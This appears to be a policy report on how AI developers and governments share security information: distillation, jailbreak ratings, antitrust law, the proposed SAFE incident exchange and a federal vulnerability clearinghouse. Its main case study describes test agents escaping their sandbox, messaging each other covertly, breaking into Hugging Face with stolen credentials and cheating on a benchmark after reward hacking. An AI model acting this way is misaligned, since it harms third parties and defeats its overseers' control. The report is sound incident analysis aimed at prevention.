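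The scale of one set of distillation campaigns shows why competing developers would want to share information. Anthropic identified over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer might also produce. But 20,000 of the accounts were linked to a single proxy network, a service that resells access to models. A rival that knew how to recognise that network could look for it among its own customers and might find most of the abuse at once. Sharing also needs to be fast, because the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release.

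IAPS says such indicators are shared ad hoc and wants NIST to lead a framework that smaller model providers and cloud platforms could also use. It acknowledges disagreement about how much distillation helps the copier. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, treats distillation as a security problem because the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). That is a fair point, but distillation also costs the members money, which gives them a stronger reason to cooperate on it than on most other threats.

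The Forum has also published a common scale for judging jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method that combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Without such a scale, firms that exchange jailbreaks can still disagree about which to fix first. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

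### The joint statement on cryptography

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. For a bug in a web browser, that means telling the browser's maker first. No company maintains the mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses, so the two firms went to the US government.

On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that unnamed American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The companies identified themselves three days later. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the official messages did not match. The three bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant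 threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Both statements could be true if the danger is mainly to well-protected secrets, but nobody outside the small group with access can check.

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of discovery. Withholding the methods is easy to defend, but without the exact dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the government and the two firms knew about the discoveries before everyone else did.

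Both firms committed themselves to several things:

- They brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which they had expected to take several more years, and will move critical systems first.
- They have tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models, so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

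The case is weaker evidence of sharing between rivals than it first appears. The firms found the weaknesses separately, and they do not say when each learned of the other's work or whether they have compared results. They do not mention the Forum. They certainly coordinated an announcement with officials, but may not have coordinated anything else. Still, two laboratories reached such findings within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, and the firms note that "American labs are not the only research labs". Staying silent about such findings for long is therefore risky.

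It also matters who took part in the decision. A bank in Brazil relies on the same mathematics as an American one, but two companies and one government decided what it would be told and when. A wider federation would give more of the affected parties a say, but more people could then leak the method.

### Which exchanges are lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals outright, chiefly those that fix prices or limit output, but they judge most exchanges of information by their likely effects, which depend heavily on what is shared. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the data is usually technical and differs from prices, costs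 or production plans. The 2015 information-sharing law goes further by exempting companies from antitrust liability when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. But Congress gave that law an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent network.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Article 101 of its founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those whose benefits reach consumers and that restrict competition no more than necessary. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat some exchanges between competitors, such as those about future prices or output, as restrictive by nature. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to ensure that organisations can voluntarily exchange information on threats, near misses,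 vulnerabilities and indicators of compromise, but it does not suspend competition law for these exchanges.

Applied to D and its rivals, US law would probably work out like this:

| What D does | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Sends its rivals the hidden text that hijacked its model | Lawful: technical, and of no use in setting prices |
| Sends a list of accounts that appear fraudulent | Lawful if each firm decides for itself what to do; a joint refusal to serve a customer could be an illegal boycott |
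| Describes what its unreleased model can do | Uncertain: a warning about danger, and also a preview of a product |
| Tells rivals it will hold the model back until March | Risky: rivals could relax their own schedules in response |
| Agrees with rivals that nobody will release before March | Close to an agreement to restrict output, whatever the motive |

The Forum's "capabilities of concern" fall in the middle of that table, and sharing may be most valuable for them. The statement on cryptography has a similar difficulty. Each firm may decide on its own that its models won't help attack encryption, but if rivals agreed on what their models would refuse to do, a customer such as a security-testing company could argue that they had jointly withdrawn a product.

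AI developers have less official guidance just as they need it. US agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in 2024 without a replacement, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has said that collaborations which help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In March 2026 the department filed a statement in a lawsuit over turkey producers' use of a benchmarking service, which shows that it is still interested in rivals exchanging data through a third party. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* lists information sharing among the attorneys general's concerns.

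#### The slowdown dispute

The line between safety and output came into dispute in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the exchange was an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions worth less, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

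Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least enable them. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). When the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

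#### Whether the fear is overstated

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the legal obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that firms can structure safety talks without one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised with its contributors the milder view that existing principles can already recognise genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation. The record partly supports this view. Banks and electricity companies have exchanged threat data through ISACs for more than twenty years, and the Forum's members have done so since March 2025. No antitrust case over these exchanges has become public.

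Just Security argues that the lack of a coordinated response to distillation shows that fear of antitrust law is deterring useful work. A firm can ask antitrust agencies for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months, and a distillation campaign can change direction in a day. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Bloomberg's report that the three firms sharing distillation data were unsure how much they could legally share. Even a favorable opinion would not remove the risk, because private plaintiffs can sue in the US and collect triple damages if they win.

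Fear of antitrust liability looks overstated for sharing jailbreaks, threat indicators and fraudulent accounts. The 2014 antitrust statement fits this data well, and an update that mentioned AI models would probably satisfy most company lawyers. CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies for something broader, a safe harbour for collaboration on AI safety and cybersecurity. The fear is justified for release dates, because an agreement to delay releases is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The companies may have hurt their case by asking for a broad exemption to slow down, since officials who distrust that request may look harder at a modest request to share security data.

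### Proposals for a dedicated body

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI threats across critical industries. No such center appears to have opened since.

The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues retains this idea. They propose that AI labs, other industries and government, a wider group than the Forum's, exchange threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons about both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. They support public funding because no company can handle the threat from hostile states alone and because some security measures make no commercial sense for a single firm. They also ask governments to share classified intelligence with labs and to adapt personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities.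 In practice, a small group of vetted staff would see material that other members could not.

Several of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, and they disclose that its recommendations could expand their markets. This conflict of interest is greater for its proposals on auditing and red-teaming than for an ISAC. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

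Rebecca Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for bringing the government and the labs closer together through an AI threat fusion center, where different organisations would combine what they know. Her main example is a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak had prompted the takedown, and access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached agreement. Hersman blames the dispute on a lack of shared facts and standard procedures, which left both sides inventing rules as they went. A common severity scale like the Forum's might have narrowed the disagreement, but it would not have settled who had the authority to decide.

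Hersman is more worried about biological attacks. Defenders already have ways to share information about cyberattacks, which are common, but biological attacks are rare, and she finds no established channel for government and industry to discuss who might use a model to attempt one. The labs know what their models can do, and intelligence agencies know who is trying to acquire such capabilities, but what the agencies know is highly classified. The Forum's agreement covers biological risks only among its six members, so it does not create a channel between government and industry.

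The June takedown also suggests why a fusion center would be hard to start. A company that reports a jailbreak to the government may lose its product for two weeks while its competitors keep theirs. Firms therefore have a strong reason to describe every jailbreak as narrow, unless the government separates the people who receive reports from those who order takedowns, or promises not to act on voluntary reports except in an emergency.

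Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He wants to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's agreement and the developers' direct lines to the government. He also asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to agencies voluntarily. His organisation would gain from that approach, but the wait for the AI-ISAC supports his point about speed. The drawback is the Forum's limited membership, which Just Security notes does not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, but that would still leave out the cloud company B and the victim C.

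In August 2026 a much larger group made a more operational request. OpenAI and more than 130 technology companies and other businesses called for a coordinated effort to help organisations deal with security threats from frontier AI, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. The call followed incidents in which unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into sensitive computer systems over the internet. Cloud companies and victims, as well as developers, must help to stop such an intrusion while it is under way, so the breadth of the signatories is encouraging. However, signing a call takes little effort, and the leading developers have not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate industry group with its own plan for sharing findings.

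## The Hugging Face intrusion and the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), under which companies would report break-ins and near misses involving AI agents to a common body. That body would look for recurring failures and recommend fixes. SAFE exists only as a draft, which its backers published on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The intrusion is a good test of the draft because SAFE would clearly cover it and both companies have described it in detail.

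### Ten weeks from first sign to disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and put the agents in an environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates of the main events, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account.

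- 12 May: during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. Later that month agents reached the internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access.
- 4 to 8 July: heavy agent traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were again exchanging messages and getting online.
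- 9 and 10 July: one agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Another found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the rest.
- 11 and 12 July, a weekend: agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, spread to several clusters and collected more credentials.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion earlier that week, announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible.
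- 19 July: an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on its own network, where agents had been widening their access since 13 July.
- 20 and 21 July: OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public.

Tracing the break-in to its source took nine days. For three of those days, Hugging Face's announcement was public while the agents were still active inside OpenAI. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it also lost some time over the weekend.

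### Who held which records

From a log of more than 17,000 actions, Hugging Face staff could reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They could also tell that the attacker was a set of AI agents, apparently running on a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions) built for security research, but they could not tell which model it was. Hugging Face suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, with no safeguards. Both guesses were wrong, because the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

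OpenAI had the agents' instructions, their reasoning, their messages to one another and the commands they sent. In the invented case, operator A and developer D are separate firms, and each has only part of this information. OpenAI was both operator and developer, which should have made the source easier to find. But knowledge was split inside OpenAI as well. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, or understand how much the agents were communicating.

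Other companies held smaller parts of the evidence. In an update of 28 July to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. One account served as a relay and another stored data. Those services presumably had login records, but a single login with valid credentials gives little reason to suspect a break-in elsewhere.

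OpenAI alone identified the agents behind the intrusion, partly by luck. The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own credentials. If the agents had stayed out of OpenAI's network after reaching Hugging Face, they would not have triggered it, and the 17,000 recorded actions might still be unattributed.

Even with both companies cooperating, the public account of the intrusion took five weeks to settle. On 21 July OpenAI attributed it to a combination of models that included the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model". A week later it said the pre-release model was a research prototype. By 26 August OpenAI had reported that the prototype drove the main break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's first announcement had not mentioned the copying.

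### Why commercial models refused to read the log

Hugging Face had found the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and it wanted AI agents to go through the full log. Staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. By Hugging Face's account, the model did in hours what would usually take days, and the analysis sent neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials outside the company.

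Red Hat, an open-source software company that helped to draft SAFE, argues from this that open-weight models were critical to resolving the threat, and in this instance they were. A vetting scheme could also have got Hugging Face past the filters, and OpenAI admitted the company to its own scheme for trusted security users after the intrusion. But vetting would not have provided the secrecy of running the analysis in-house. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

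SAFE would constantly face this problem because most of its evidence would be logs of this kind. Its analysts would need their own models, or an agreement with the commercial providers, before the first report arrived.

### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three events that SAFE members would agree to report: an AI system accessing or exploiting a third party's system without authorisation, a breach of confidential information, and an AI system continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. The July intrusion fits the first two.

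A drawback of the rule about continued probing is that it depends on what the operator suspects, and an operator that watches its agents less closely will suspect less. The other two events do not require suspicion, but someone still has to notice them.

Under the draft, a company could not avoid reporting an incident by claiming that nobody meant harm: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." If an agent or its operator mistook a real system for a simulation, the company could give that as the cause but would still have to file a report. This is a sensible rule for agents. No person at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face, and the models' recorded reasoning is mixed evidence of intent. One agent noted that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it as a way to get the answer. An intent test would have delayed notice to Hugging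 Face while lawyers argued about what a model believed.

Members would also report what Axios calls "certain near misses". In May, OpenAI's team saw an agent reach the internet against its instructions without entering anyone else's system. This harmed no one, but it showed that the barrier did not work. A narrow definition of a near miss would exclude such cases, while a very broad one would give analysts too many reports of agents that tried a blocked web address and gave up.

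The drafters borrowed a good deal from ordinary cybersecurity, where reports normally cover intrusions that have already happened. For AI agents, earlier events may be more informative, because a developer can see a model trying to get around a restriction long before it succeeds. OpenAI later found that such attempts had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A near-miss rule that counted only single dramatic events would not capture a trend like that.

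### What members would keep, and how SAFE would review it

After an incident, members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. These records would cover what the agent did and under whose authority, which a STIX indicator leaves out. If SAFE's experts could also examine the records, SAFE would come closer to a shared audit network than the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does. However, the published accounts do not make clear when members would have to hand the records over, which is a much bigger commitment than preserving them.

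Credentials are the most dangerous item on the list, since a stolen password in an evidence file may still work. Members could revoke credentials first, or keep only their hashes. Most are long and random enough to hash safely. In July, Hugging Face could have circulated hashes of the credentials the intruder had used, and any AI developer could have hashed the credentials in its own agents' traces and looked for a match. OpenAI's traces contained 14 Hugging Face credentials by 10 July. This would have worked only if OpenAI had run the search and both companies had hashed the credentials the same way. It would have revealed nothing to developers that found no match.

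SAFE's reviews would look beyond the model. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the official summary of the draft, lists models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and supply-chain dependencies. The July intrusion supports this approach, since OpenAI found causes at several of these levels:

- Training had rewarded some agents for cheating on their tasks, which may have encouraged them to cheat on the test.
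- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.
- Agents that were supposed to work separately could leave messages in a service they all used.
- The team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who handled the July outage did not have the same information.

Reviewers who examined only the model would have found the cheating but probably missed the breakdown between the two teams. If they had examined only the network, they would have found the shared service but not the apparently impossible tasks that kept the agents searching.

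SAFE would publish recommendations based on these reviews. Where appropriate, it could also publish tests, detection rules, reference configurations and machine-readable policies. These would be more useful to most companies than the incident reports. A small firm may not have time to study OpenAI's technical report, but it could run a ready-made test of whether its agents can leave messages for each other.

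### Who would control the findings

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, says no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. SAFE's governing body would represent groups from across the field. The draft invites model deployers, AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, so all four firms in the invented case could join. The summary does not specify how seats or votes would be divided.

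To be neutral, SAFE would need rules on when a member must withdraw from a review, as well as a balanced board, because the same few firms have several roles in a large incident. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped draft SAFE and also advised OpenAI on the July intrusion. Hugging Face was a victim of the intrusion and a co-author of the draft. Neither did anything improper, and the draft probably benefited from their experience.

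Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", which presumably lets them follow the work without voting on it. Companies may worry more about what an agency reads than about whether it votes. After the June takedown of Anthropic's models, a developer might hesitate to describe a new failure with officials present. SAFE could show observers only finished findings, but governments would then have less warning of serious trouble.

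An affected organisation is entitled to early notice, but the summary gives it no veto over SAFE's conclusions. A veto would be hard to reconcile with the promise that no vendor controls the findings, and it would let a company suppress an embarrassing lesson that others need. A victim may still have good reason to object to the timing, for example if a public report would describe a vulnerability it has not yet fixed. A right to ask for a short delay would deal with most of those cases.

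### The deadlines, with the July dates filled in

Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of their data, and Axios reports the other limits. EU data-protection law also uses 72 hours, and US securities rules use four business days. The table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Duty | Limit in the draft | Date for OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
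|---|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | 20 July onwards | Told Hugging Face by 21 July; was still notifying other services on 28 July |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure | 72 hours | 23 July | Reported no effect on its customers' data |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 24 July | SAFE did not exist |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate | 19 August | Published preliminary findings on 21 July |
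| Give an update on remediation | 90 days | 18 October | Described its fixes on 26 August |

OpenAI therefore met or beat every deadline that could have applied, even though it was not a member. Hugging Face also went public quickly, in the same week that it detected the intrusion. The deadlines would make more difference to a company that preferred to stay quiet, but the 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and such a company could usually cite one of them.

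When the reporting period starts matters more than how long it lasts. If it had started with the break-in on 11 July, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due on 16 July, three days before OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. A workable rule has to start the period when the company becomes aware of the incident, but large companies become aware gradually, as OpenAI did. Starting the period when any employee recognises a reportable event would push companies to improve their internal reporting, whereas waiting until senior staff know would reward companies for keeping bad news from them.

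### What SAFE could have changed in July

If OpenAI had been a member of SAFE and the near-miss rule had covered the events of late May, a report would have been due on 1 June, almost six weeks before the break-in. This counts from 26 May, the first date on which OpenAI records unintended internet access. SAFE's analysts might have seen the danger in agents that leave each other messages. Even if they had not, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write the report and get it approved, which would probably have brought the message board to the attention of the people who later handled the outage. Such a report is the most plausible way SAFE could have prevented the intrusion, mostly through its effect inside OpenAI.

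It is still far from certain, because a team will not report a near miss it does not recognise, even if the rules require it to. OpenAI says that it did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access meant for containment.

The duty to preserve evidence might also have helped. If OpenAI's staff had been required to copy the contents of the shared service before rebuilding it, someone might have read the agents' messages and noticed that agents in separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI might then have waited longer to resume testing. It evidently kept other records of the messages, since it has published some, so the problem was that nobody read them in time.

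A report on the outage itself would have come too late. OpenAI opened that incident on Sunday 5 July, so a confidential report would have been due by Thursday 9 July. Agents entered Hugging Face's servers two days later, on Saturday 11 July. No committee could have received the report, analysed it and sent back advice in that time.

SAFE would probably not have identified the source any sooner either. Hugging Face could have submitted a confidential report by about 17 July, but it had already disclosed the intrusion publicly on the 16th, and OpenAI had nothing to match against it until its own alert on the 19th. A fast query to every developer then running security tests, asking whether its agents had accessed Hugging Face, might have saved three or four days. Perhaps a dozen organisations would have needed to answer. The published outline of SAFE includes confidential reports and notices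 to affected parties, but no such query.

The deadlines also would not have stopped the agents once they were inside Hugging Face. Stopping them depended on Hugging Face's own monitoring and on how quickly its staff responded over a weekend. SAFE's recommendations could afterwards improve monitoring and response times at other companies, but this would help only with later intrusions.

Cybersecurity Dive notes that Anthropic's models also escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. An exchange of this kind should detect similar failures at two leading developers early. If one developer had described its failure in enough detail, the other could have checked its own test environments for the same weakness.

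### How far the aviation comparison holds

SAFE's backers say they modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

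The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took it over. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send reports voluntarily. NASA's staff remove the names before adding a report to the database.

ASRS also offers limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, though it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. SAFE offers no similar protection, and the newsletter TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights."

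*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and describes reporting systems along seven dimensions. ASRS and SAFE differ on most of them:

| Dimension | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Finding hazards before they cause accidents | Learning from incidents and recommending controls |
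| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Organisations, to a body that represents the field |
| Type of incident | Unsafe situations in flying and air traffic control | Unauthorised access, breaches, continued probing |
| Whether harm has occurred | Usually not | Often, with some near misses |
| Enforcement | None; reporting is voluntary and earns some protection | Members agree to report; no penalty announced |
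| Anonymity | NASA removes names | First report confidential, public report may follow |
| After the report | Alerts to those who can fix the hazard, and a public database | Shared controls and a remediation update |

The most important choice may be whether reports come from individuals or organisations. A co-pilot can file a report with NASA without asking the airline. The equivalent in the July case would be an engineer on the team that saw the agents' messages in May writing to an outside body that promised confidentiality. SAFE's draft gives independent researchers a role but otherwise relies on companies, where managers and lawyers have to approve a report. Individual reporting would be hard to arrange because a useful report about an agent often contains trade secrets, whereas a pilot's report about a confusing runway sign usually does not.

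The comparison also conflates two aviation systems. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's harness is like a flight recorder, which experts could examine after an accident. But ASRS relies mainly on people's written reports. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which the National Transportation Safety Board conducts in the United States, and the Board has legal authority to take the recorder. SAFE would do both jobs without the leniency that encourages pilots to report to NASA or the Board's legal power to obtain evidence.

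Flight recorders are also hard for a crew to alter. An agent that gains control of the servers that run its harness might be able to change its own record, and in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A harness would be a better flight recorder if it sent its log, as hash-chained entries, to a system outside the agent's reach.

Copying the aviation immunity would protect the near miss in May but not the July break-in, because the break-in caused real damage and unauthorised access to computers can be a crime. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. This result is odd but defensible. Companies have the least reason to report near misses, and others could learn the most from them, so a safe harbour limited to near misses might achieve much of what SAFE needs while leaving victims free to sue.

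### Objections and the backers' replies

Most critics start by objecting to the lack of a safe harbour. TinyFish argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand in court the records a company preserves to help others learn. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, says there has been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. According to Axios, the alliance is betting that the cybersecurity industry's habit of exchanging threat intelligence will carry over.

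That bet looks optimistic. Unlike an indicator, a SAFE report would often describe the reporting company's own failure, and the 2015 US information-sharing law may not cover a full account of how a company's agent misbehaved. Enthusiasm at a security conference in August is also weak evidence that a company's lawyers will approve such a report in the week after a break-in.

TinyFish overstates the added risk for serious incidents. A US company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so OpenAI would have had to keep its July traces even without SAFE. SAFE adds the most risk for near misses, where a company expects no lawsuit and would otherwise let the logs expire.

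The SAFE proposal also has a gap in enforcement. The Linux Foundation presents SAFE as a way to learn, without a focus on blame or enforcement, and members would soon stop reporting incidents if SAFE punished them for what they disclosed. But SAFE could suspend a member for hiding a reportable incident and still treat every honest report leniently. Ostrom's principle that penalties should start small would fit well here. Without a penalty for failing to report, the firms with the worst incidents could stay silent and still benefit from the reputation of membership.

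The absence of the leading developers is harder for the alliance to fix. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all missing at the launch. If SAFE had been running in July with Hugging Face as a member but not OpenAI, it would have received Hugging Face's record of 17,000 actions but none of the traces that explained them.

The backers reply that SAFE's procedures would apply equally to open and proprietary systems. They have also moved the alliance from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, was troubled that one company largely directed the group, and expects the move to make it easier for others to contribute. The move addresses suspicion of Nvidia, but the alliance's interests still differ from those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The alliance campaigns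 for open models, which its website calls foundational to secure AI, while the two companies earn most of their money from closed ones. Joining would mean lending their names to that campaign. SAFE would be more likely to attract them if a company could take part in the exchange without joining the alliance.

SAFE also lacks a finished record format. It lists the kinds of evidence to preserve, but no published schema specifies the fields, their types or how to express times. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both submitted their July records, analysts would have had to match them by hand or with a model that didn't refuse to process them. The Linux Foundation says it deliberately began with an open draft so that developers, cloud providers, researchers and others could shape the result. That approach is reasonable for the governance rules but less suitable for the format, because companies are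 choosing how to log their agents now, and each month of delay leaves more incompatible records to reconcile.

The first draft has another gap because the drafters published it three weeks before OpenAI's full account of 26 August, so it could not reflect what that account revealed about May. They can use the comment process to write a near-miss rule that takes the May case into account.

### Status in December 2026

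SAFE is not in operation. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of the alliance wrote the draft. The alliance launched on 27 July 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* lists Nvidia, Adobe, Capital One and Cisco among the first partners. By 11 August it had more than 120 member organisations. On 2 September, Vaughan-Nichols reported the alliance's move to the Linux Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced on 14 September.

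In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. By early December, SAFE still appeared to have no final text, opening date or list of companies that had agreed to report. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have joined. The figure of 120 is the number of alliance members, and a company can be a member without promising to report anything.

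## Gold Eagle, the US government's vulnerability clearinghouse

The US government runs Gold Eagle, and companies choose whether to take part. SAFE's draft, by contrast, lets governments observe the exchange but not control it. Gold Eagle opened in July 2026 and handles only software vulnerabilities, which AI models now find faster than people can fix them.

### What the president ordered

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse should coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't duplicate work. It should also find and confirm vulnerabilities itself, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution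 of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and water utilities, take part voluntarily.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and said that it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The announcement quotes three cabinet secretaries and the National Cyber Director but does not name a participating company. Several bodies share the work:

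- The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.
- CISA helps to run it, and continues to run an older programme for disclosing vulnerabilities.
- The Pentagon provides support. The order also requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and the National Cyber Director.
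- The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a federally funded research organisation, runs the system that takes in reports. It also operates the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes vulnerability reports to the people who can fix the software.

### From a model's finding to a water utility

Suppose a model at developer D finds a flaw in an open-source library used in a water utility's pump controllers. The public documents suggest the following route, but they leave something undefined at every step.

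1. D scans the library. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop D and, say, a government team from searching the same code twice. The order doesn't specify who assigns the code or whether D has to ask before it starts.
2. D reports the flaw through VINCE, the institute's online system. An institute spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. But CISA describes Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel, according to ExecutiveGov, so it is unclear whether D should file one report or two. Neither the order nor the launch statement sets a format for reports.
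3. Software, and perhaps an analyst, checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it already. The documents do not say what evidence D must supply. A working exploit would settle the question quickly, but it would also be dangerous to store.
4. Gold Eagle ranks the flaw against others. It has not published its criteria, so D cannot tell whether the number of affected systems counts for more than intelligence about what attackers are planning.
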